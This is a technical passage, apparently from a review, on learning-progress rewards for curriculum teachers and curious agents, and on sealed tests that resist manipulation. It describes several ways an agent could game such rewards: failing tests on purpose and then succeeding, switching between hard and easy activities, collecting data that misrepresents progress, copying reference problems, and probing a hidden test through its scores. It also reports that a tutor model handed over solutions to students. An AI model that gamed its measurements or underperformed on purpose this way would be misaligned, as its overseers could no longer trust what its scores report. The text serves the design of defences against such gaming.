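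Kanitscheider and colleagues compared the two measures. With the bidirectional measure, the agent learned to obtain 82 items at least 5% of the time. With the unidirectional measure it reached 79, but it repeatedly lost and regained a large share of its items. The researchers trace these cycles to the way items group together. When the agent improves at collecting a surface item such as a sapling, the teacher requests that item more often. The agent then spends more time on the surface and improves at other surface items, so the teacher requests those more often too. Meanwhile the agent forgets how to obtain underground items, and the teacher doesn't react because the unidirectional measure ignores declines. After 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, the teacher detects some progress underground again, and the agent quickly relearns the lost items.

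This is a forget-and-relearn cycle in a real learning system, sustained by clipped scoring. Nobody programmed the cycle, and the teacher did not plan it. The evidence is one run per measure, because each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, although the researchers say that runs varied little. The instability during the runs is more informative than the three-item gap at the end.

Colas and colleagues tested how agents recover from a sensor fault. The agents learned four modules, one of which was pushing a second cube. After 237,500 episodes, the researchers shifted the agents' perception of that cube, and average success over the four modules dropped by about a quarter. Agents using CURIOUS regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, while agents choosing modules at random took 78,000. This result is averaged over ten trials and is statistically strong, but it shows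 only that CURIOUS beats random choice, not that the absolute value of learning progress beats other ways of detecting a decline. The researchers used a sensor fault because they could not trigger ordinary forgetting on demand. Their evidence on ordinary forgetting is a single run, in which the agent's competence at picking up and placing a cube fell around episode 80,000 and the agent then practiced that module more.

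### Successors for language models

Absolute learning progress is still in use. In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), an agent built on a small language model predicts its own success rate for any goal written in words. The progress score is the absolute difference between the estimator's current prediction and that of an older copy of itself. Because similar goals have similar representations, practice on one goal also updates the estimates for goals like it.

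Gaven and colleagues ran eight trials in a text game with 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible. This was the only method to reach 90% success in every category without expert-made groups of goals, though an agent that used those groups learned faster. None of the comparisons used signed or clipped progress, so the experiment is evidence for better estimates of progress, not for using the absolute value. The method also adds a possible source of false progress, since the score changes whenever the estimator corrects an old mistake, even if the agent's skill hasn't changed.

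Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) used absolute progress as their baseline in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*. They tested it in Craftax, a survival game for which they wrote 256 goals. When all the goals mattered equally, absolute progress beat both uniform sampling and a rule that favored goals of medium difficulty. When only one goal mattered, it did badly, because there is no change in success to measure on a goal the agent has never achieved. With absolute progress alone, the success rate for placing a furnace stayed at 0%. It reached 79% when the researchers added a language model's advice on which other goals would help and when the agent was ready for the target.

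Most curricula for training language models now measure difficulty instead. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, kept the running average of Matiisen and colleagues but replaced the change in score with the absolute advantage. During training, the model answers each problem several times, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation. If a share p of the answers is correct, the average absolute advantage is

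2√(p(1 − p))

The score is 1 when p is 0.5, and 0.6 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. It measures how mixed the results are, not whether they have changed. If the model forgets part of a task and p falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the task gets more attention, but if p falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the task gets less. A category of new true-or-false questions that the model can only guess at would keep the top score as long as its answers varied.

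The method still improved on random ordering in many tests. A model with 3 billion parameters rose from 7.5% to 10% on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, though random ordering did as well or better on some other tests. *DUMP* (2025) uses the same quantity, averaged over a sliding window, with a bonus for categories the teacher has rarely tried. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) trains a predictor of how much the rewards for a question will vary, so the teacher can choose questions before the model has answered them. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) observes that most current methods rely on simple scores and rules based on difficulty. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) is an exception, because it rewards the teacher for validation accuracy above a baseline, so the reward can go negative.

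### Two tasks that overwrite each other

Suppose a learner can hold only one of two skills at a time. After a session on task A, its success rate is 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, and after a session on B the numbers are reversed. Its average success stays at 0.5 however long the teacher alternates. The teacher's reward depends on how it counts the changes:

| What the teacher counts | Reward per switch | Reward after ten switches |
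|---|---|---|
| Absolute change on both tasks | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 12 |
| Absolute change on the trained task, from start to end of the session | 0.6 | 6 |
| Signed change on the trained task, from start to end of the session | 0.6 | 6 |
| Signed change on both tasks | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | 0 |

Signed scoring therefore also fails if it covers only the task being trained, because the learner forgets A while the teacher is measuring B. Matiisen and colleagues avoid this by comparing each score with the previous score on the same task. When the teacher returns to A, the score has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2, and this change of −0.6 cancels the later gain from relearning A.

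The order of averaging and taking the absolute value also matters. If the changes on A alternate between −0.6 and +0.6 and α is 0.1, as in Matiisen and colleagues' experiments, the running average settles at about 0.03 in absolute value, and the teacher soon stops favoring A. ALP-GMM takes the absolute value of every change first, so its average would stay at 0.6. Averaging first works only when the swings are short compared with the period the average covers. A learner that spends a long time losing a skill and then a long time regaining it will still show large progress in both phases.

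Pappalardo and colleagues define the value of a curriculum as the learner's final performance over all tasks, weighted by importance. Ranking tasks by how much the learner would improve on each if trained on it is guaranteed to give the best choice when all tasks are equally important, training on one task doesn't change performance on the others, and training now doesn't affect how well the learner can learn later. Overwriting violates the second condition. If the teacher included the effect on the other task, which it overlooks, the value of a session would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Pappalardo and colleagues' own method would miss this effect too, because it prompts the language model only for beneficial effects between tasks.

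Forgetting is common, and complete overwriting is an extreme case of it. *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proves, for a well-behaved class of learning problems, that a curriculum always causes forgetting when its tasks have different best solutions. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) bases the choice of the next task on how far the learner has mastered each one, rather than assuming that the best choice is the task where performance is rising or falling fastest. It reports much better results than the algorithms of Matiisen and colleagues, but the designer has to supply more information about how the tasks are related.

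### Noise that looks like progress

A teacher can also see progress where nothing has changed at all. Take a task on which the learner always succeeds half the time, and suppose the teacher estimates the success rate from 20 trials, then from another 20. Each estimate has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/20) ≈ 0.11, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of √2 times that, or about 0.16. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so

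expected absolute progress ≈ 0.8 × 0.16 ≈ 0.13

Signed progress would average zero, since rises and falls are equally likely, and clipped progress would average half of 0.13.

On a hard task where the learner is just starting to succeed, going from 0% to 5% between tests, apparent progress averages 0.05. The exact average for the unchanging task is 0.125, two and a half times as high. Choosing between these two tasks, the CURIOUS rule would give the unchanging one about 71% of the choices it doesn't make at random. ALP-GMM is more exposed to this error because it compares single episodes. If every episode of an unchanging task scored 0 or 1 with equal chance, the task's apparent progress would average 0.5.

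More trials reduce the noise, but slowly. With 200 trials per estimate, the false progress is still 0.04. To get a reliable reference for competence, Gaven and colleagues ran 2,048 test episodes per group of goals after every 1,000 training episodes. That would cut the false progress to about 0.012, but testing then takes more episodes than training.

Averaging signed changes before taking the absolute value takes less computation. The intermediate scores cancel when ten successive changes are added, so the average change on the unchanging task has a typical size of about 0.013. A task that really gains 0.05 per test still averages 0.05. Fitting a slope through several scores, as Matiisen and colleagues do, has a similar effect.

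The teacher can also wait longer between the two measurements, but it then reacts late when the learning curve bends. Kanitscheider and colleagues calculated this trade-off. If each measurement uses n trials with variance σ², the time between them is Δt and the curvature of the learning curve is μ″, the expected squared error in the estimated slope is approximately

2σ²/(n Δt²) + (μ″)² Δt²/4

The first term is noise, which shrinks as the interval grows, and the second is the error from treating a curve as a straight line, which grows with the interval. The total is smallest at Δt = (8σ²/(n(μ″)²))^(1/4), so a teacher needs 16 times as many trials to halve the best interval. For the unchanging task the curvature is zero, so a longer interval is always better.

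A designer could also set a significance threshold of two standard deviations, here about 0.32, and ignore any smaller change. The unchanging task would then cross the threshold in only about 4% of comparisons, and its average apparent progress would fall from about 0.13 to 0.015. But this fixed threshold would also hide the hard task's gain of 0.05, so the teacher would need to compare tests several rounds apart or set a lower threshold where success rates are near zero and the noise is smaller.

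### When the rewarded party can cause the forgetting

Absolute progress can be a sensible guide for a teacher that only chooses tasks and doesn't plan ahead. A recent decline is good evidence that practice will help, since the learner has already shown it can do the task. Pappalardo and colleagues use the score this way, to forecast what the next session will achieve, but they judge the whole curriculum by a signed total. In Matiisen and colleagues' simplest algorithm, training on task B may damage performance on task A, but the teacher measures the change on A only when it next picks A. The algorithm doesn't connect the choice of B with the later reward for repairing A.

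The teacher's limited foresight does more than its limited access to keep it from causing forgetting on purpose. Choosing tasks is enough to make a neural network forget, so a teacher that planned over many sessions could learn to cause declines. If it maximized the total absolute change on the two tasks above, it would earn at most 2 by raising both from 0 to 1 for good, but 2.4 from two switches of the overwriting learner, and more from further switches. The choice between absolute and signed reward would therefore become important for such a teacher. Matiisen and colleagues used simple rules because a teacher trained by reinforcement learning would need many complete training runs. Pappalardo and colleagues cite earlier work that did train a teacher this way, using a great deal of computing.

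If the learner received the reward, it could earn it without forgetting anything, because a success rate measures behavior and an agent can fail on purpose. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time could fail every test in one round and try properly in the next. Each switch would earn 0.9 of absolute progress while its skill stayed intact. CURIOUS and MAGELLAN combine teacher and learner in a single agent, but they reward its actions only for reaching goals and use the progress score only to select those goals, which removes the direct incentive to fail.

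Kanitscheider and colleagues' exploration bonus could be gamed in a related way. The agent earns extra reward for collecting items it can't yet obtain reliably on request. An item stops earning the bonus once the agent's success rate on it passes 0.1 and earns it again if the rate falls back below 0.1, so an agent that planned across many episodes could keep the bonus by failing requests for the item on purpose. The researchers report no such behavior. Their training discounts future reward at every step, so the agent had little chance of discovering a strategy whose reward comes so much later. They did block a faster version, in which the agent drops an item and picks it up again within an episode, by giving the bonus only when the agent holds more of the item than at any earlier point in that episode.

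A signed total over all tasks is the safer reward for any teacher that can plan. Matiisen and colleagues' signed rewards add up to the final scores, but in the version that tests one task at a time, each task's final score comes from its last training session. With the overwriting learner, starting from zero, that total would be 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, although the learner's true success rates at the end add up to only 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Their other version tests every task after every step, which removes this discrepancy but requires more testing. The teacher can still use declines to decide what to practice next, as long as they don't add to its reward.

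## Faking progress by changing what is measured

An agent can earn reward without any change to its model if the test gets easier between measurements. The same-data rule prevents this, but some early curious robots didn't use it and only checked whether their recent errors were lower than their earlier ones.

### Switching between hard and easy activities

Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* (2004), start from a simple measure of this kind:

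progress at time t = E(t − 150) − E(t)

E(t) is the average of the robot's last 150 prediction errors. The robot could score well by bumping into walls at random, which makes it very hard to predict what happens next, and then stopping to look at a wall, which is easy to predict because nothing changes. The average error falls after the switch, and the formula counts the fall as learning.

Suppose the robot's error averages 8 while it bumps into walls and 1 while it looks at them, and neither figure ever improves. The robot changes activity every 150 steps and compares each period with the one before:

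| Activity | Average error | Signed progress | Clipped progress | Progress since it last did the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumping | 8 | – | – | – |
| Looking | 1 | +7 | 7 | – |
| Bumping | 8 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| Looking | 1 | +7 | 7 | 0 |

A robot that was really learning to follow a ball might reduce its error from 5 to 4.8 in the same time and earn a reward of 0.2. Switching once from bumping to looking earns 35 times as much.

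Like forgetting and relearning fixed data, alternating between the activities is mainly a problem when rewards are clipped. Under signed progress, the robot can keep at most one unearned reward of 7, by starting with the hard activity and ending with the easy one.

Oudeyer and Kaplan's robot chose whichever action it predicted would bring the most progress at the next step, without adding up rewards over time. The older average in the formula is already fixed when the robot chooses, so that action is always the one with the lowest predicted error. Taken literally, the formula would keep such a robot in front of the wall, except for the one action in ten that it picks at random.

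### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007), Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner explain that the problem had not shown up earlier because researchers had tried the simple measure only on robots with a single kind of activity, such as moving the head to follow bright spots. A robot that both grips objects and watches other creatures move would be comparing its errors in one activity with its errors in the other, which has no clear meaning. They add that the reward for switching between activities can exceed the reward for getting better at either.

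Their solution, an algorithm called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), compares the robot's errors only within similar situations. A robot looking at a wall compares its error with its error the last time it looked at a wall, and finds no progress (final column of the table). An earlier system by Schmidhuber did this in a grid world, where two situations counted as similar only if they were the same state. That does not work for a real robot, whose sensor readings never repeat exactly, so IAC has to learn which situations belong together.

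The robot stores each experience as a set of numbers: its sensor readings, its action and what it sensed next. All experiences start out in one region. When a region holds more than a set number of them (250 in the 2004 version), the algorithm cuts it in two along one sensor or action variable, such as the pitch of a sound the robot makes. It tries many cuts and keeps the one that minimizes

n₁V₁ + n₂V₂

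where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of experiences on each side and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of what the robot sensed next. A good cut therefore separates situations with different outcomes. The algorithm later cuts the new regions in the same way.

Each region has its own predictor and its own list of errors, which grows only when the robot acts in that region. *R-IAC* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2009) calculates a region's progress by comparing the older and newer halves of its recent errors. Their later SAGG-RIAC does the same with competence. Unlike SAGG-RIAC, R-IAC keeps the sign of the difference, so rising errors count as negative progress.

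Before acting, the robot works out which region each possible action would fall into, and usually picks an action from the region where it has recently made the most progress.

Oudeyer and colleagues tested IAC in a simulation with a two-wheeled robot and a toy that responded to the robot's sounds. The toy moved randomly at some pitches and jumped to the robot at others. At the rest it stood still, so its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the easy pitches that made the toy jump. It then moved on to the pitches where it had to learn the effect of its wheels, and it largely avoided the random ones.

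The researchers measured learning on the wheel-driving situations with a separate set of examples they had collected beforehand. Over 100 runs, IAC reached its final level of error about 2.6 times as fast as random action, and its final error was lower. The comparison did not include a robot that measured progress without regions, so it shows that IAC explores well but not how much of the benefit comes from comparing similar situations.

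### Where the regions fail

The regions protect the robot only when they separate hard situations from easy ones. Until the robot's experience is first divided into regions, bumping and looking share one list of errors, so the robot can still earn false progress by switching between them. If difficulty depends on something the robot cannot sense, no division will reliably separate hard situations from easy ones.

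Splitting a region in two also creates some false progress. In the 2007 version, both new regions inherit the old region's full error list. Suppose half the errors on that list came from bumping and half from looking, and together they averaged 4.5. The new region for looking starts with a past average of 4.5 and then records errors of 1, so it appears to improve until the inherited errors drop out of the calculation.

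Baranes and Oudeyer also found that when IAC splits a region where the robot is learning equally well everywhere, the robot tends to explore one half and neglect the other, because it always goes where measured progress is highest. The regions also keep shrinking, which narrows exploration. Their revised algorithm, R-IAC, splits regions where progress on the two sides differs most, and it chooses regions at random, with higher probabilities for those with more progress. It also gives each new region only the errors that belong to it, so new regions no longer inherit false progress.

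R-IAC also keeps the old, larger regions and continues to measure progress in them. This makes the robot less dependent on good cuts, but it again mixes errors from different activities in the same list. Suppose a large region covers both bumping and looking, and the share of bumping falls from 50% to 20%. The average error falls from 4.5 to 2.4, although the robot has become no better at either.

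Hou and colleagues replace the regions with a second network, which learns to predict how large the previous model's error would have been for a given observation and action. The reward is that expected error minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. When the agent looks at a wall, the reward compares its error with the error expected for a wall, so switching to that view brings no reward once the second network is accurate. If the second network overestimates the old error, the agent still receives reward without learning. They prove that the reward is at least proportional to the information gained, but the proof assumes an exact average over the old model's errors, which the network only approximates.

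### Data the agent has chosen

Own-stream scoring measures progress on data the agent has chosen. The same-data rule allows this, so an agent can satisfy the rule and still mislead its designer.

Mittal and Gupta show this with a model that predicts two separate quantities. The designer's test depends only on the first, but the agent collects data only about the second. Suppose an update lowers the model's error on the second quantity from 5 to 4 but raises its error on the first from 1 to 2. The agent earns a reward of 1, even though the model's error on the test has risen by 1. The agent can earn reward this way at every step while the model gets steadily worse at what the designer wanted.

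If each reward covers only the latest data, the total can also grow without limit. For example, an agent might move back and forth between two places, where the correct value of the second coordinate is 0 in one and 1 in the other. If the model adjusts fully on each visit, its squared error on the local data falls from 1 to 0 every time, so 30 visits earn a total reward of 30, but the model ends up accurate only for the last place. Scoring the whole history would subtract the damage done to the other place, but not the damage to the first coordinate, because the agent has never collected any data about it.

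Mittal and Gupta also measured the gap on their grid puzzles, at several levels of bias in the agent's data. At bias levels of 0 and 0.5, progress was 29.0 to 30.0 on the agent's own stream but only 0.72 to 0.74 on the sealed test, which the agent could neither choose nor alter. The stream score was about 40 times too high. At a bias of 1, the model got slightly worse on the sealed test.

The stream score of 29 must come from adding up gains on data that kept changing, as in the example of the two places. Mittal and Gupta cap the loss at about 4.6 nats per prediction, so average signed progress on a single fixed set of data could never add up to 29. The gap was just as large with no added bias, so own-stream scoring can overstate learning even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

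### Scoring on fresh samples

A partial remedy is to train the model on one sample and measure its progress on another. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) compared several progress measures for a teacher that chose a network's training tasks. The simplest, prediction gain, is the drop in loss on the same sample the network just trained on. Self prediction gain uses a fresh sample from the same task, target prediction gain uses a sample from the task the designer ultimately cares about, and mean prediction gain uses one from a task picked at random.

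Like one-step progress on a frame of static, prediction gain is too generous. Graves and colleagues worked out by how much, for small training steps. An example's gradient gives the direction in which the network's parameters would have to change to alter the loss on that example fastest, and its length gives the rate. If α is the size of a training step, then approximately

true progress = α × |average gradient|²

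prediction gain = true progress + α × (variance of the gradient)

On pure noise, different examples change the network's weights in different directions. The average gradient shrinks to zero, but the variance across examples does not, so prediction gain continues to reward noise.

For example, a model might predict a random value that is +1 or −1 with equal chance. With a loss of half the squared error, its best prediction is 0, which gives a loss of 0.5 each time. If it sees +1 and moves its prediction from 0 to 0.01, the loss on that sample falls by 0.00995, to 0.49005. On a fresh sample, the same change lowers the loss by 0.00995 if the value is +1 and raises it by 0.01005 if the value is −1. The loss on fresh samples therefore rises by 0.00005 on average, which correctly shows that the model has learned nothing.

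But a single fresh sample is a noisy measure, and the biased measure, prediction gain, did better in the experiments. On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, prediction gain clearly beat choosing tasks at random, self prediction gain beat it by less, and the other measures matched random choice or did worse. Graves and colleagues concluded that prediction gain was the most consistent signal for ordinary training and suggested that progress is best judged locally. This advice suits a teacher choosing from a fixed list of useful tasks, but it is riskier for an agent that can seek out noise, because the bias does the most harm on noisy data.

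Testing on fresh samples can also stop an agent from earning reward by giving away the answers. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) trained language models as mathematics tutors and rewarded them for what a simulated student learned. In earlier work, researchers had retested the student on the same problem with the tutor's words still in view, so a tutor could raise its score by stating the solution. Macina and colleagues instead tested the student on a new variant of the problem and hid everything the tutor had said. They also measured the student's level before the conversation, so the tutor could not earn a larger gain by first making the student worse.

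The new test no longer rewarded the tutor for handing over solutions, but it didn't penalize the tutor for doing so either. Without an explicit rule against it, the tutor still handed over solutions in 61% of conversations, with the same measured gain for the student.

Self prediction gain still lets the agent choose the task. In the two-coordinate example, a fresh sample of the second coordinate would show the same improvement as the old one and would not reveal the damage to the first. The method also requires new samples on demand, as *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) points out. A program that generates exercises can supply them, but a robot often cannot return to the same situation.

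Scoring an agent on a target set prevents it from choosing what is measured, but can leave it with almost no reward early in training. Graves and colleagues trained a network to repeat sequences of bits, with the longest sequence and the most repeats as the target. A network trained only on the target learned nothing, so it needed easier tasks first. Early practice on those tasks may not yet improve the target score, which gives the teacher that selects tasks little to guide it. The network still learned somewhat faster when the teacher was rewarded for target prediction gain than when tasks were chosen at random.

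The agent must also be unable to copy the target set. In *CompassPlay* (2026), a proposer model writes problems for a solver model to practice on. The proposer gets a higher reward when training on its problem would change the solver in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. With 32 hidden mathematics problems as the reference set, the solver's average accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher on coding and about 2.7 points higher on mathematics than when the proposer was rewarded for difficulty.

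In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the proposer could see its reference theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the proposals eligible for reward were near copies of it, many with only the names changed. Under a reward for difficulty, the share of copies fell below 1%. The researchers reduced the copying by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the reference. A proposer could still try to get around this by restating the same theorem in different words.

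## Scoring progress on a sealed test

A reward for progress becomes unreliable when the agent can influence the data used to measure that progress. Mittal and Gupta propose that, before training starts, the designer fix a distribution of test data that the agent cannot choose, alter or inspect. The agent may train on any data it chooses, and its reward for each update is the signed drop in the model's loss on the test data.

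The loss on one test item is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. This is a code length in nats rather than bits. Unlike Schmidhuber's full measure, it doesn't include the size of the model, but a sealed test makes that omission less important, because storing a copy of the agent's whole history doesn't help a model predict data the agent has never seen.

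### The exact theorem

Let L(θ) be the average loss of a model θ over the whole test distribution, and let θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_T be the versions that the model passes through during training. The reward at step t is

r_t = L(θ_{t−1}) − L(θ_t)

and the rewards telescope, as they do for any fixed data:

total reward = L(θ₀) − L(θ_T)

If no model can have a loss below L_min, the total cannot exceed L(θ₀) − L_min. Mittal and Gupta checked this proof by computer.

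The theorem fails if the designer drops any of its conditions. If the test changes from step to step, the intermediate losses no longer cancel, which is why scoring the agent on its own data stream fails. If the designer clips negative rewards to zero, the agent can earn unlimited reward by repeatedly getting worse and then recovering. Without a lowest possible loss, the total reward would still equal the true improvement but would have no upper limit.

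### A finite test

In practice nobody can average over a whole distribution. The designer draws n examples from it and measures the average loss on those, L_n(θ). Some models will do better on the sample than they deserve. Let Δ be the largest gap, in either direction, between L_n(θ) and L(θ) for any model the agent could reach. Then

total reward on the sample ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

The rewards on the sample telescope, so they sum to L_n(θ₀) − L_n(θ_T). The first model's loss on the sample is at most L(θ₀) + Δ, and the last model's is at least L(θ_T) − Δ, so the total reward is at most L(θ₀) − L(θ_T) + 2Δ.

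This bound doesn't depend on the length of the run because, when the sample stays the same, the intermediate sampling errors cancel along with the intermediate losses, leaving only the errors at the start and the end. If the designer instead drew a new sample for every comparison, with a typical error of 0.01 nats each time, the independent errors would add up to a typical total of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 nat after 10,000 steps.

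The size of Δ depends on how many models the agent can reach. If there are N of them, fixed before the designer draws the test, and every loss lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

Δ ≤ R √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of a random sample strays from the true average, applied to each of the N models in turn. In the experiments R is 4.605 nats, the cap that Mittal and Gupta put on the loss. For 8,000 models, 200 test examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm of 320,000 is 12.68, so

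Δ ≤ 4.605 × √(12.68/400) ≈ 0.82

and 2Δ is 1.64 nats. That is a loose guarantee, since it allows unearned reward of more than a third of the largest possible loss. A test of 20,000 examples would reduce it to 0.16. The number of models matters much less: with 8 million models and 200 examples, the bound is 2.04.

Mittal and Gupta measured the gap for finite families of models and found that it shrank in proportion to n^(−0.527), close to the n^(−0.5) in the formula. The measured gaps were also below the formula's upper limit.

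A model family with continuous settings has infinitely many members, so the bound needs a measure of how many meaningfully different models the family contains in place of N. For linear models, the logarithm of that number grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The bound is much weaker for neural networks. A small network with a million weights of 32 bits each can take 2^32,000,000 forms, and the designer would need about 94 billion test examples to bring 2Δ down to 0.1 nats. This count of forms is crude because training reaches only a fraction of them, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate that fraction. Mittal and Gupta concede that the bound becomes uninformative once a network is large enough to memorize the test.

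### Why noise has only a finite amount of reward

The third theorem covers the parts of a test where the answers are random. For any model, the expected loss on such a part splits into two terms:

loss = entropy of the answers + divergence

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The loss therefore can't fall below the entropy, and

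total reward from the random part ≤ starting loss − entropy

For the lamp that flashed four colors at random, the starting loss was 2.25 bits per flash and the entropy was 2 bits, so the loss can fall by at most 0.25 bits per flash.

The theorem applies to the distribution, so it doesn't fully protect a finite test. If a test has 200 randomly colored grid cells, a model that memorized their colors would have nearly zero loss on the sample. The extra reward from memorization would count toward the 2Δ of possible error.

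An agent can also earn reward by improving its probabilities without changing any of its answers. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.6. Its average loss is 0.55 nats. If it raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.33. When Mittal and Gupta rescaled a model's confidence in this way, its loss changed and its accuracy stayed the same in all 20 runs. The model has improved at compression, so the reward is accurate, but a designer who cares only about correct answers would be rewarding a change that doesn't produce more of them.

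### How the reward compares with others

The scheduler experiment, with its 24 families of learnable grid puzzles and eight families of noise, tests whether the reward is useful as well as hard to fake. The scheduler used a standard method called EXP3, which keeps a weight for each family and favors those with large weights. After training on a family, it multiplies that family's weight by

exp(ηr/p)

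where r is the reward, η sets how fast the weights change and p is the probability with which the scheduler had chosen the family. Dividing by p compensates families that it rarely tries. Mittal and Gupta kept the scheduler the same and changed only the reward.

Two of the rival rewards come from earlier work on curiosity. RND rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards errors in predicting features of the next observation, using features that help identify the agent's actions. Each version trained for 5,000 steps, and the results are averages over 20 runs. Accuracy is the share of active grid cells that the model filled in correctly.

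| How the scheduler chose | Accuracy | Final loss (nats) | Training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only learnable families | 39.1% | 1.728 | 0% |
| Signed progress on the sealed test | 38.7% | 1.748 | 21.9% |
| Uniformly at random | 37.6% | 1.773 | 25.0% |
| Each family in turn | 37.1% | 1.778 | 25.0% |
| RND | 37.1% | 1.751 | 25.1% |
| ICM | 34.7% | 1.808 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 33.8% | 1.845 | 50.4% |

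The sealed-test reward came closest to the scheduler that knew which families were learnable, but its accuracy was only 1.1 percentage points higher than that of random choice. It beat RND in 17 of 20 runs, though their final losses were almost equal. Even avoiding noise completely improved accuracy by only 1.5 points over random choice, so the experiment left little room for any reward to do much better. The sealed-test reward also had an advantage because it was computed on the same kind of data as the final evaluation.

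Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the lead is narrow and base their argument on the share of training spent on noise. This argument works well against prediction error but not against ICM, which spent less time on noise and still had the second-lowest accuracy. A reward also has to help the scheduler choose among the learnable puzzles, and ICM may have done this badly.

### Memorizing the test

A sealed test stops measuring learning if the agent gets access to the test data. Mittal and Gupta showed this by training a model directly on a test of 24 examples. The loss on those examples fell by 2.39 nats, which the reward would count as progress, but the loss on fresh data from the same distribution rose by 1.50 nats. The reward would therefore overstate the change by almost 3.9 nats.

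The finite-test theorem still holds here, but Δ is so large that the bound gives no protection. A model that can give any answer to each of 24 examples can get all 24 right and still be wrong on every other example.

### Learning the test from its scores

An agent that never sees the test data can still learn about them from its rewards. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on a test with hidden yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The vote adds up the slight advantage that each of these lists has over chance.

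With 4,000 hidden answers, the better half of the random lists would average only about 50.6%. But a majority vote over the 500 best of 1,000 lists would score about 61%, even though the attacker had learned nothing about the subject. The false advantage grows like √(k/n) for k submissions and n answers. When Blum and Hardt tried the attack, the final list did much better than chance on the 4,000 answers used to compute the score, but no better than chance on 8,000 others.

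Mittal and Gupta ran a similar attack on compression progress. The attacker had 8,000 chances to propose changes to a model and see the resulting score on a 200-example test. Its measured progress exceeded its true progress by an average of 3.24 nats, above the threshold of 1.64, and the attack succeeded in all 20 runs.

In the theorem, N has to count every model the attacker might have submitted, because it chose each one in response to earlier scores and would have submitted others if those scores had been different. The result is therefore consistent with the theorem, even though the bound for 200 examples and N = 8,000 is 1.64. Even if each of the 8,000 answers had been a plain yes or no, there would be 2^8,000 possible sequences of answers. With that number as N, the bound is about 34 nats, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 4.6. The length of the run doesn't affect the bound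 for a given set of models, but a longer run with more feedback enlarges the set that the agent can reach.

A larger test takes more queries to attack. With 8,000 queries, the attack succeeded in every run on tests of up to 800 examples and in none on tests of 3,200 or more. In a version with full grids, where the test was large compared with the number of queries, the gap stayed below the threshold.

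### Giving the agent less information

Mittal and Gupta tried four ways to release less information about the test:

| Method | What the attacker receives | Average gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | The exact score on the same 200 examples | 3.24 |
| Fresh subsampling | A score on a newly drawn subset each time | 1.37 |
| Rounding | A coarse version of the score | 0.00 |
| The Ladder | A new score only after a clear improvement on the best so far | 0.00 |
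| One-shot release | A single score | 0.00 |

All four kept the gap below 1.64, but fresh subsampling did so only by a small margin. Subsampling makes each score noisier, but an attacker with enough queries can average out some of the noise. One-shot release gives the attacker no scores to respond to during training, but it also leaves an honest agent without a reward during that time, so it suits a final check better than a curiosity reward.

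Rounding works only if it is coarse. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, rounded its scores to 0.00001 at the time of Blum and Hardt's paper. Chance alone moves a score on 4,000 examples by about 0.01, so this rounding hid almost nothing, and the majority-vote attack still worked.

These defenses come from research on holdout data, which an analyst sets aside to check a result. The work began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a follow-up by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, showed how reusing holdout data in an ordinary analysis can make it unreliable. They generated 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no method could predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. They then picked 500 attributes that seemed to correlate with the labels in both the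 training data and the holdout data, and combined them into one predictor that was over 63% accurate on the holdout data.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the same result on the holdout data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which the analyst already knows. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the holdout result with added noise. The method can answer a very large number of questions as long as the analyst seldom overfits. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives a rule of thumb that the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number of holdout examples, so doubling the holdout data allows about four times as many uses.

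The Ladder, a simpler variant for competitions, stores the lowest loss so far. When a new submission beats that loss by more than a set step size, the Ladder publishes the new loss, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old number. With a step of 0.05 and a stored loss of 0.40, a submission with a loss of 0.37 gets back 0.40, and one with a loss of 0.31 gets back 0.30.

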